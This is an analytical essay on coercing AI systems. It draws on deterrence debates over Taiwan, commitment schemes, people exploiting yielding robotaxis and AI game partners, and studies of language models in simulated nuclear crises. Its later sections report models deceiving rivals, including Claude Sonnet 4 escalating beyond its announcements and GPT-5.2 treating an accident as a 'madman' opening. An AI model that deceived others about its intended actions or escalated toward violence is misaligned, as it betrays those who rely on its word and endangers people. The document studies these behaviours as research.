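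Supporters of a clear commitment worry more that China will guess wrong. Matt Turpin argues in Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* that ambiguity was reasonable when China could not mount an effective attack. Now that China has the world's largest navy, he thinks ambiguity may persuade its leaders that they could attack without an American response. China would then be like the rival in the bargaining example that makes a low offer because it wrongly thinks the machine is weak. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson calls Grey's conduct in July 1914 the most famous case of an ambiguous commitment being blamed for a war. Grey would neither promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral nor guarantee to defend France and Russia.

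Critics of clarity have practical objections. RUSI's *Why 'Strategic Ambiguity' Trumps 'Strategic Clarity' on Taiwan* cites the view that a guarantee would be needlessly provocative, and militarily unsound given the heavy American losses in wargames. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* points out that a clear promise would have to specify the response and what triggers it, including whether a blockade or pressure short of war would. A rule for a machine would have to specify the same things, and a rival can operate just below any trigger. Turpin himself expects successful deterrence to push China further towards indirect coercion.

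Clarity can also mean promising not to fight. In Brookings' *Cross-Strait Crossroads* (2026), Jennifer Kavanagh recommends an explicit policy of nonintervention because she doesn't consider Taiwan a vital American interest. That policy would give up the deterrence, however partial, that the United States gets from ambiguity even if it wouldn't fight. If it would fight, it loses nothing by being believed, provided that Taiwan doesn't become reckless.

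The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. A War on the Rocks article on a November 2019 survey in Taiwan concluded in favour of ambiguity, but a reply in the same publication argued that the survey's results supported clarity. After workshops with leading experts, Brookings concluded that the two camps hold different assumptions about how Beijing reads American signals, and that nobody yet has strong enough evidence to decide between them.

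American policy has meanwhile become harder to read. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said Xi had asked whether he would defend Taiwan and that he had declined to answer. Referring to himself, he told reporters, "There's only one person that knows that." He also described a delayed $14 billion arms package for Taiwan as a good negotiating chip. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) contrasts these remarks with President Joe Biden's pledges to defend the island, and calls the result "unstrategic ambiguity". In September the American ambassador to China, David Perdue, said the policy had not changed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official*.

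### Proving a policy without exposing its weaknesses

A state that wants a rival to know what its AI will do faces the problem Japan had in 1904, because the evidence that would convince the rival may also help the rival win. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for AI agents. To make conditional promises to each other, they must reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Lonergan adds that secrecy makes it especially hard for states to signal their military AI capabilities by demonstrating them.

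The owner can reveal the machine's policy without revealing its payoffs. In the bargaining example, the owner can prove that the machine will refuse any offer below 0.6 and still keep the machine's losses from war secret. The rival learns the policy, which prevents a war, but not the payoffs that would let it push a weak machine down to 0.3. The owner can likewise disclose what the machine will fight for without revealing how it will fight.

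It would be easier to prove to a rival that an AI will follow its published rule if a short program applied the rule and decided whether to fight, while a separate, much larger AI system planned the operation in secret. The rival would then need proof only that the short program follows the rule and that the larger system can't overrule it.

Cryptography could supply part of the proof. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes a commitment scheme, which works like a sealed envelope. The sender gives the receiver a coded string that commits the sender to a message without revealing anything about it. Later the sender reveals the message, and the receiver can check that it is the original one.

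In peacetime, an owner could seal each clause of its machine's rule this way. In a crisis over the province, it would open the clause about the province and leave those about other territories sealed. The rival could then verify that the opened clause was not a bluff invented during the crisis.

However, one of those sealed clauses might cancel the open one. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could, in principle, show that none of them does, without revealing anything else about them. Such a proof is feasible for a short list of rules. It is much harder to prove how a large neural network will behave in every possible situation, which is another reason to keep the decision to fight in a small program.

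Letting the rival submit test cases would be riskier, because the rival could find a secret threshold as quickly as the fishing boats found the coastal battery's threshold. The owner should therefore choose which statements to prove.

A mathematical proof also doesn't show that the program controls the weapons. Inspectors would have to check the installed hardware, and they might learn where it is and how to disable it. If both sides trusted a neutral inspectorate, it could report only whether the installed program matches the sealed one. The rival could still try to blind the sensors the program uses to detect an attack, so the owner would need to keep the sensors' number and positions secret.

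The rival also needs assurance that the machine will leave it alone if it complies. This is harder to prove than a threat, because the owner has to show that nothing else under its control will attack, including systems it has never disclosed.

Finally, the owner could replace the program the day after the inspection. To give the rival time to react, the owner could promise 30 days' notice of any change, with inspectors sealing the hardware in the meantime. But if the rival learns from the notice that the owner is about to become much stronger, it has 30 days to attack first.

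## What people do when they face a cautious machine

A rival that has inspected a machine knows whether it will give way, but people who share the road with self-driving cars have to learn this from experience or hearsay. Their behavior afterward is some of the best available evidence on how people treat a machine they expect to yield.

### Chicken at the crosswalk

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) modeled crossing the street as a game of Chicken between pedestrians and drivers. Because automated cars avoid risk by design, he suggests that pedestrians will be able to step out in front of them with impunity.

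Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing at once and loses 10,000 if a car hits them. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below about 1 in 10,000. So the pedestrian waits for a human driver who, perhaps drunk or looking at a phone, would fail to stop one time in 1,000, but steps out in front of an automated car that would fail one time in 100,000. Pedestrians yield to human drivers partly because those drivers are unreliable, much as Schelling's man gets his way by rocking the boat.

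This works only if pedestrians can tell self-driving cars from human-driven ones, a condition Millard-Ball raised, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*. With the same numbers, pedestrians who can't tell the difference will wait for every car if more than about 9 per cent of cars have human drivers.

Millard-Ball thought the outcome might make city neighbourhoods friendlier to pedestrians, according to UC Santa Cruz, where he worked. But it would also slow automated cars down in towns and could put people off using them. In his blog post *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050.

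### Pushing in front of self-driving cars

In many news stories, people take advantage of robotaxis' caution. Anchorage Daily News' *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024) describes laughing cyclists who held up a Waymo robotaxi by weaving in front of it. Futurism reports that a protester trapped three passengers in another Waymo for six minutes, punching its windows and threatening to kill them, while the car stayed put because a person was too close.

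Stories like these don't show how common the behaviour is, but *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) measured it using recordings from Waymo's sensors. The study compared 706 occasions when a human driver cut in ahead of a Waymo with 3,172 when one cut in ahead of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of a human. Yet drivers left less than 5 metres in 9.1 per cent of the Waymo cases, against 14.4 per cent of the others, so they seem to have limited the risk they took.

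Some of these drivers may have deliberately exploited a car they knew would give way. Others, as Alhuraish and colleagues point out, may have learned that a Waymo brakes reliably, which makes a shorter gap safer. Speed could also explain part of the difference. Drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, while those who cut in ahead of a human driver were typically going 3.8 km/h faster. A car that is pulling away can safely cut in closer.

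In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, a small field test in the Netherlands, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) asked 18 drivers to wait at a junction while a test car approached, and to lower a hand at the last moment when they would still pull out in front of it. The same professional drove the car every time, which removed differences in driving style. In some runs the car had a fake sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel. Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps when they thought the car was driving itself. They also cut in more closely after overtaking it, and more closely still when they had been given favourable information about its behaviour.

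Expectations therefore matter even when the machine drives exactly like a person. But the participants at the junction only signalled what they would do. Virtual reality studies have a related weakness. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) warns that participants may come to expect the simulated car to stop every time, and so step out less cautiously than they would on a street.

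Surveys suggest, with exceptions, that people are more willing to commit or excuse aggression against automated cars than against human drivers. *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (Liu, 2022) summarises a survey of 998 drivers in China and South Korea, who said they would be more likely to drive aggressively towards an automated car than towards a human driver. In *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, 956 people watched a video of a car braking repeatedly in front of another. When the questions drew attention to the victim, participants judged the aggression less harshly if the victim was an automated car. In another of Liu's surveys, however, drivers were as willing to be polite to automated cars as to human drivers, and a 2019 study he cites found almost no difference in how people negotiated with the two.

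### Robotaxis become more assertive

For years Waymo's cars gave way to almost everyone. The journalist Katherine Bindley told NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that if a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other go first. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (June 2025) reported that the cars had since begun to roll forward at crosswalks before pedestrians had quite reached the other side, and a Waymo product director confirmed that engineers were testing such behaviour.

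In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), another Waymo director, Chris Ludwick, explained that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which he called necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, a car that never crosses a double yellow line gets stuck behind a parked delivery truck, so Waymo's cars now drive round the truck as a person would.

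Ludwick gave disruption as the reason for the change and didn't say that other road users had been exploiting the cars. The change still shows that an operator can decide that always giving way is too disruptive and alter that behaviour with a software update, which endangers anyone still relying on it. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Even before the change, the cars didn't always yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a reporter who recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past while he tried to use a marked crosswalk.

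Waymo says its cars have had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, so it had some room to make them drive more assertively. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a CNN investigation had found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. It isn't possible to tell from close calls alone whether the new driving style caused them.

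### Games against an AI partner

On a road, it is hard to separate what people expect of a machine from how they feel about taking advantage of it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) separated the two in nine experiments with almost 2,000 people, most of whom played a single game for small sums of money. Some played with an anonymous human and others with an AI. In the first experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason like a person, and it did cooperate as often as human players had.

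In their version of Chicken, cooperating means swerving. Each player gets 70 points if both swerve and nothing if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Trust game, the first player can take a safe 30 points for each side or leave the decision to the second, who then chooses between 70 each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player.

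| Game | Expected cooperation from a human | Expected cooperation from the AI | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected the AI to cooperate about as much as a person would, but they cooperated less with the AI whenever they could profit by betraying it. In the Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than they would have earned by cooperating. In that game, the difference in cooperation with AI and human partners was small and not statistically significant, so a simple wish to beat the machine doesn't explain the other results.

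Guilt may explain more. In another game, a partner could take a risk to do the participant a favour, with nothing to gain. Among participants who received the favour, 43 per cent returned it when the partner was human and 22 per cent when it was an AI. Those who exploited the AI felt much less guilty than those who exploited a human.

In Chicken, a player interested only in money should go straight if the partner is more than 40 per cent likely to swerve. Partners swerved 69 per cent of the time, so going straight earned 69 points on average and swerving about 54.5. Anyone who swerved gave up about 14.5 points, or 29 cents. Fewer people did that when facing a machine, so they behaved more like calculating agents against the AI than against other people.

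This mechanism differs from the one in the argument for easy coercion, which depends on rivals foreseeing that the machine will yield. These participants thought the AI was no more likely to yield than a person, but they pushed it anyway. In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, expects both effects to combine if people realise that a robot will be "cooperative no matter what".

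The evidence is weakest for Chicken, the game closest to coercion. The 13-point difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction. When they repeated the experiment with different descriptions of the AI, people still exploited it in the Trust game, but more of them cooperated with it in Chicken. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative in general, perhaps because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

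The effect also varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. As second players in the Trust game, 56 per cent cooperated with the AI and 66 per cent with a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rates were 42 and 41 per cent. Japanese participants who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

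A modest effect could still exist in Japan, but it is significantly smaller than in the American data. The result does not extend to all of East Asia, since the Chinese and South Korean drivers in Liu's survey said they would treat automated cars worse. Some people may be more likely than others to exploit a cautious machine.

### Machines that display anger

Drivers also restrain one another with angry looks, which, as Karpus and colleagues remark, a self-driving car can't give. A computer agent with a face can imitate one. In *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents on Negotiations with Humans* (2011), Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch had people negotiate over several issues with agents that showed anger, happiness or neither. People conceded more to the angry agents than to the happy ones, even though they knew they were dealing with computers.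 The effect appeared whether the agents showed anger on a face or in text.

This matches what happens when people negotiate with angry people, and it suggests that a machine can gain from looking angry without feeling anything. But people lose very little by conceding in a laboratory negotiation. A government would want to know whether the machine also behaves differently when it looks angry, and a rival with a copy of the software could find out.

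Assertive machines may also make people angry. In one of Liu's surveys, 622 people read about annoying driving, and those told that an automated car was responsible reported more anger than those told that a human was. If that holds in a crisis, a machine could provoke a rival more by standing firm than a human commander would.

### From roads and games to armed confrontation

In the laboratory version of Chicken, a crash left a player only 40 cents worse off than swerving, so going straight paid even if the partner was only 40 per cent likely to swerve. With the payoffs used earlier for a military crisis, a rival has to be more than 90 per cent sure that the other side will back down. Many people who would push an AI partner for 60 cents would presumably not risk a war on the same evidence. Pedestrians risk their lives, but they can watch the car slow down before stepping into the road.

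People's lack of guilt toward machines probably also matters less between enemies. The experiments compare a machine with an anonymous stranger, whom most people treat rather kindly. A general may feel no such kindness toward an enemy commander, so replacing the commander with a machine may change little. People may still hesitate to kill, though, and attacking an uncrewed system doesn't require killing anyone.

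The participants were online workers, while governments have analysts, intelligence services and time to rehearse. Professionals may be better at spotting a machine that always yields, but they should also be better at recognising when it won't. Karpus and colleagues found no consistent link between experience of game theory or economics and willingness to cooperate with the AI, but this is only weak evidence of how trained strategists would behave.

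States also meet repeatedly, whereas most of these participants played once. Earlier research that Karpus and colleagues review found that algorithms can learn to get people to cooperate over many rounds, but that cooperation collapses once people know their partner is a machine. Repetition may not restore the restraint missing from a single game, but it does give the machine's owner time to notice that others are taking advantage of it and to change its policy.

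The main limit of the comparison is the machine's purpose. A weapon, as Payne observed, isn't built to protect whoever steps in front of it. Road studies show how people act once they expect a machine to yield, but they can't show that anyone would expect a machine built to win to do so.

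## What AI models do in simulated crises and bargaining games

Researchers have also tested how language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, behave under pressure by having them lead an imaginary country or play a simple game. If the argument that AI is easy to coerce holds for these models, they should be predictable, unemotional and ready to yield whenever fighting would leave them worse off than yielding.

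### Three chatbots in a nuclear crisis

In February 2026 Payne returned to the subject of his 2019 essay with a tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. In each game, one model led Alpha, a country with more and better nuclear weapons, and the other led Beta, which had a much larger army.

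On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its real one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw only descriptions of these actions, but the program gave each one a number between −95 and 1,000, with the first actual use of a nuclear weapon at 450. The side whose action had the higher number gained territory, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

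Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win, but half ended in an outright win well before then. The wins in the table exclude the three games that models played against themselves, while the last column covers all 21.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins | Actions that matched the announcement |
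|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 | 50% |

### A restrained model and its deadlines

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 came close to being the easily coerced agent. It recognized that it was losing territory, but it put avoiding nuclear war ahead of getting the territory back. Its rivals learned that they could escalate and it wouldn't follow.

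Payne concludes that GPT-5.2 had convinced its rivals it would stay passive. Over the whole tournament, rivals rated its resolve "highly credible" 51 per cent of the time, more than for either other model. The figure was 67 per cent in the deadline games, where GPT-5.2 fought, but only 43 per cent in the games without a deadline, slightly below Claude Sonnet 4's 46. In the games GPT-5.2 lost, its rivals seem to have trusted its restraint but dismissed its threats, and Claude Sonnet 4 described it as a systematic bluffer.

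Payne suspects that this restraint came from training in which people reward a model for harmless-sounding answers, though he can't prove it without access to OpenAI's records. If he is right, GPT-5.2 yielded because of something like a scruple, not because it calculated that fighting would be too damaging. As long as the scruple lasts, a rival can exploit it as easily as it could exploit such a calculation.

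GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight of its deadline games against other models, but in only one of its six appearances without a deadline. In one 12-turn game against GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and judged that its rival's resolve might be weakening, because an earlier nuclear threat had come to nothing. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy major cities and won outright.

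In another game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. The rule used earlier for learning from such a record would have put the chance of a nuclear strike on the next turn at 5 per cent. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, although Gemini 3 Flash had predicted that it would stick to conventional forces.

The deadline may not have caused the change. In one of the deadline scenarios, the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and in another, defeat would end the nation's independence. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of these stories. There were also few games. A player with an even chance in every game would win at least six out of eight about 14 per cent of the time, and would lose four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. The jump in nuclear use, from one in six to eight in eight, is much harder to attribute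 to luck.

### The madman and the deceiver

Gemini 3 Flash acted the madman, describing unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of its turns, compared with 14 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and none for GPT-5.2. When its actions differed from its announcements, they were harsher about as often as they were milder, so rivals couldn't correct for the difference. Rivals rated its resolve "highly credible" only 26 per cent of the time, and it won a third of its games.

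The instructions encouraged some of this by describing Beta's leader as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote about its reputation for unpredictability when it played Beta. Payne replies that every model played both countries and kept its own style in each.

Claude Sonnet 4 deceived its rivals in a more regular way. When it chose a mild action, it had announced that action 84 per cent of the time. Once it moved well into the nuclear range, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Its rivals saw this record every turn but didn't adapt. A simple tally would probably have revealed the pattern, so these games may understate how predictable Claude Sonnet 4 would be to a rival with good analysts.

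### Threats, concessions and credibility

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from symbolic ones to surrender. No model chose any of them during the tournament, even when it was losing, though a losing model might reduce the violence. The mildest action any model took was returning all forces to their original positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

Threats usually failed. The models made 285 explicit threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude Sonnet 4 made 34, and their success rates were nearly the same. Rivals de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, including alerts and demonstrations. For the actual use of nuclear weapons, Payne's paper gives the rate as both 18 and 14 per cent, while his summary for King's College London,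 *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives 25.

These percentages need to be compared with the rate at which rivals de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. If that rate was 10 per cent, threats helped considerably, but if it was 30 per cent, they did nothing or made matters worse. The game also gave a threatened model very little assurance, because backing down lost territory and nothing stopped the rival from pushing again on the next turn.

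Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of deterring it. The evidence is one game in which Claude Sonnet 4 played itself. Each copy believed the other's threats, they reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and the game ended by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible and played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini 3 Flash, which found each other unreliable, reached the nuclear level on turn 1. Three games with such different results can't establish a link between credibility and escalation. The content of the credible statements probably matters more, since a believable promise of restraint should have the opposite effect to a believable threat of attack.

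### Accidents

The program sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps harsher. The chance of this was 5 to 15 per cent for each such action, depending on how great a risk of miscalculation the model had reported. Only that model was told that the change was an accident.

Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted models to consider doing so. Rivals tended to mistake accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it now had a "madman" window, because its rival might think it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

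An accident in the tournament made one side's move harsher, which could frighten or provoke the other side, whereas an accident in Schelling's rowing boat drowns both passengers. The models therefore had less reason to fear a loss of control than leaders in a real crisis would.

Accidents also produced two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of limited strikes in the other, and the program turned both into attacks on cities. Each happened on the last turn, so chance may have contributed to the result. Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose an all-out attack, on turn 4 of the scenario in which striking first supposedly meant survival.

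### What the scoring rewarded

In the Chicken matrix used so far, a player loses 1 point by giving way and 10 in a crash. Payne's scoring was almost the reverse. The side that chose the milder action lost ground, while a nuclear exchange mostly wore down both sides' forces. The scoring deducted nothing for dead civilians or ruined cities, and the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A calculating player would escalate too with payoffs like these, so the models' refusal to concede doesn't show that they would also refuse if war were ruinous for both sides.

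One rule rewarded crossing the nuclear threshold. A threat to destroy cities had a value of 850 but counted as only 350 until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The models didn't see these numbers, but they saw how the territory changed after every turn.

The deadline also gave a losing side a good reason to gamble. A large enough gap between the two sides' actions could erase a big lead, and the rival could not retaliate after the last turn. A rival who thought carefully about the rules could have predicted GPT-5.2's late attacks without knowing anything about its character.

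The tournament didn't test commitment in the strict sense either. According to the detailed rules, each side saw the other's announcement only on the following turn, together with the action itself. No player could therefore make an irrevocable commitment in time for the other to see it and back down. The results are better evidence about reputation than about the quickest way to coerce a calculating agent.

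### Where the escalation comes from

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, raised a more general objection. They ran their own wargame between Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The AI players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, and at first also chose their own aims.

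In the first version, the two states held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for battlefield use. The players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. The players used nuclear weapons only in this version.

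League and Dawson suggest that the goals written into a game may cause the escalation that Payne attributes to the models. Others blame the text that models learn from, which contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and concede they can't tell these explanations apart. Their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the form of the moves, and either difference could have mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, changing one feature at a time.

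The owner of a military system would give it objectives, so the third version is probably closer to real use than the first two. If League and Dawson are right, the owner's instructions strongly affect whether the system yields. A rival would then learn more from reading them than from studying the model.

### Chicken in a single round

Simpler games make it easier to see what the models are responding to. In *GT-HARMBENCH* (2026), Cobben, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios about risks from AI, each based on a standard game (Chicken in 379 of them). Each model answered for both sides without learning anything about the other player.

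Both copies swerved in 77 per cent of the Chicken scenarios on average, but the models differed widely. The figure was 97 per cent for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, 95 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, 40 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast and 27 per cent for the small Chinese model Qwen3 8B.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also played in Payne's tournament, where they attacked each other with nuclear weapons. They almost always swerved in these scenarios, which spelled out how bad a crash would be. This supports the view that the structure of a game explains much of the escalation.

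It also makes these models look easy to bully. If both copies swerve in 97 per cent of games and choose independently, each goes straight about 1.5 per cent of the time. A rival who knew this and had the payoffs in the matrix would expect about 0.83 from going straight, close to the maximum of 1.

When Cobben and colleagues told six models that the other party had said it would swerve, crashes rose from 6 to 26 per cent. They rose to 38 per cent when the other party had signed a binding contract to swerve. The models often made the best response, which was to go straight, and they collided because both copies had received the same assurance.

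A calculating agent behaves this way, exploiting a rival that has committed to yielding. These prompts don't test whether the same models would yield to a rival that had committed to going straight, which is the more important question for coercion.

The models also chose more selfishly when payoffs were given as numbers. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to the stories, choices that were best for both sides combined became 10.6 percentage points less common across Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, averaged over 14 models. When the researchers removed the story from the Prisoner's Dilemma and left only the payoffs, models made the self-interested choice about 91 per cent of the time. An AI adviser may therefore act more like the textbook calculator when it receives a crisis as a table of payoffs than when it receives an embassy cable.

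Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including Chicken and a version of Chicken in which the crash is worse. An index of how often the models took the risky option was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25. That is below the matrix's break-even point of 10 per cent, so most of these models would be worth challenging if they behaved the same way in that game. However, Affonso pools the two versions of Chicken, so it is unclear whether higher stakes made the models more cautious.

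### When the models know the end is coming

GPT-5.2's late attacks have a parallel in a much simpler game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), models chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for a model was attacking a peaceful rival, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then being attacked while doing nothing. Four models each played 20 games in each of four versions, for 320 games.

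| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% |
| Two players, known to last ten periods | 100% |
| Two players, unknown length, with public messages | 42.5% |

Anthropic's Sonnet never started or suffered a war in the basic version, but all its games ended in war when it was told how many periods the game would last. Several models' explanations for this used backward reasoning from the last period, which also undermines deterrence in Selten's chain-store game. Most attacks came at the start, and 60 of the 80 games with a known length ended in the first period.

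Allowing messages seemed to reduce the number of wars, even though the models could read each other's messages only from the second period on and nearly all the wars, with or without messages, broke out in the first. Merely knowing that they would be able to talk apparently made the models less likely to attack. Only wars in which both sides attacked at once became less common, falling from 27 to 7. One-sided attacks went from 25 to 27, so a peaceful model was about as likely as before to face a rival that struck first.

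A calculating agent should stop cooperating once the other player can no longer reward or punish it, but not every model does. In Affonso's ten-round cooperation games, which include several forms of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. A rival that defected in the last round could therefore often exploit Claude Opus 4.6, but not Gemini 3 Pro.

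### How much a rival could gain

Researchers trained an opponent to exploit the Go program KataGo, but none of these studies did the same with a language model. Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected, which is enough to estimate roughly what a rival could earn.

The table applies those rates to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table leaves out the special behaviour in the last round.

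| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Rival's average if it always cooperates | Rival's average if it always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 1.94 | 1.19 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |

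A rival that knew these figures would do best to cooperate with the first three models, because they punish almost every defection, so their predictability protects them. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperates more often with an opponent that has just defected, so its predictability harms it by giving a rival that learns this a strong reason to keep defecting.

The protection that retaliation gives a model in the Prisoner's Dilemma may not carry over to Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who punishes a defector also earns more in that round than by cooperating, but in Chicken, punishing a driver who goes straight means crashing. A model that reliably retaliates when doing so earns it more may still swerve when retaliating would mean losing 10 points.

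A cooperative model's results also depend heavily on which model it plays. Cobben and colleagues calculated how different models would do against each other. When each model played a copy of itself, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best joint outcome most often, but its rate fell by almost 21 percentage points with other partners. Most of the drop came from Prisoner's Dilemmas in which it cooperated and the other model didn't.

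### Consistent models can still surprise a rival

When Cobben and colleagues gave 13 models the same 278 scenarios five times each, 92 per cent of the results matched the most common result for that scenario. Chance alone would produce a fairly high figure, since five coin tosses match their own majority about 69 per cent of the time on average, but the models were still clearly consistent.

A model can be much more predictable than a person and still be dangerous to coerce. Suppose it swerves for a committed driver in 92 per cent of runs. A rival who throws out the steering wheel then has an expected payoff of 1 − 11 × 0.08 = 0.12, only slightly better than the −0.1 it would get by leaving things to chance. Over ten such crises, the risk of at least one crash is about 57 per cent.

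A rival also has to know how the model assesses its situation. GPT-5.2 kept its word more often than either of its opponents in the tournament, but its late attacks still surprised them. Claude Sonnet 4, the best forecaster, missed by an average of 85 points on the scale that ran up to 1,000. But 6 per cent of its forecasts were at least 200 points too low, and underestimates that large could decide a game.

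Small changes to a question can also change how models respond. In games where two players had to choose the same option, Cobben and colleagues found that shuffling the options made models succeed 10.5 points less often. A rival that tested a copy with slightly different wording might therefore mispredict what the real model would do. Few of these models seem to have behaved differently because they suspected a test, since Cobben and colleagues found signs of this in only 0.34 per cent of the reasoning they checked.

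League and Dawson warn that running one model a thousand times gives a precise answer that may still be biased. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how humans would fight a war, but it matters much less to a rival that plans to coerce the model, because the rival only needs to predict what the model will do. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, AI-run France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else was happening in the game. An opponent who knew that could have prepared for the invasion years in advance.

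Knowing how one model behaves may be of little use against another from the same company. Among the models Chupilkin tested, GPT-5 had the highest share of games ending in war, at 96 per cent, while its successor GPT-5.2 was the one that gave way to rivals in Payne's open-ended games. The two studies used different games, so the models may differ less than these results suggest. But Affonso gave every model the same games and still found large differences between companies' older and newer models. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso's figures for the larger models are less certain, because each played only once against each fixed opponent in each game.

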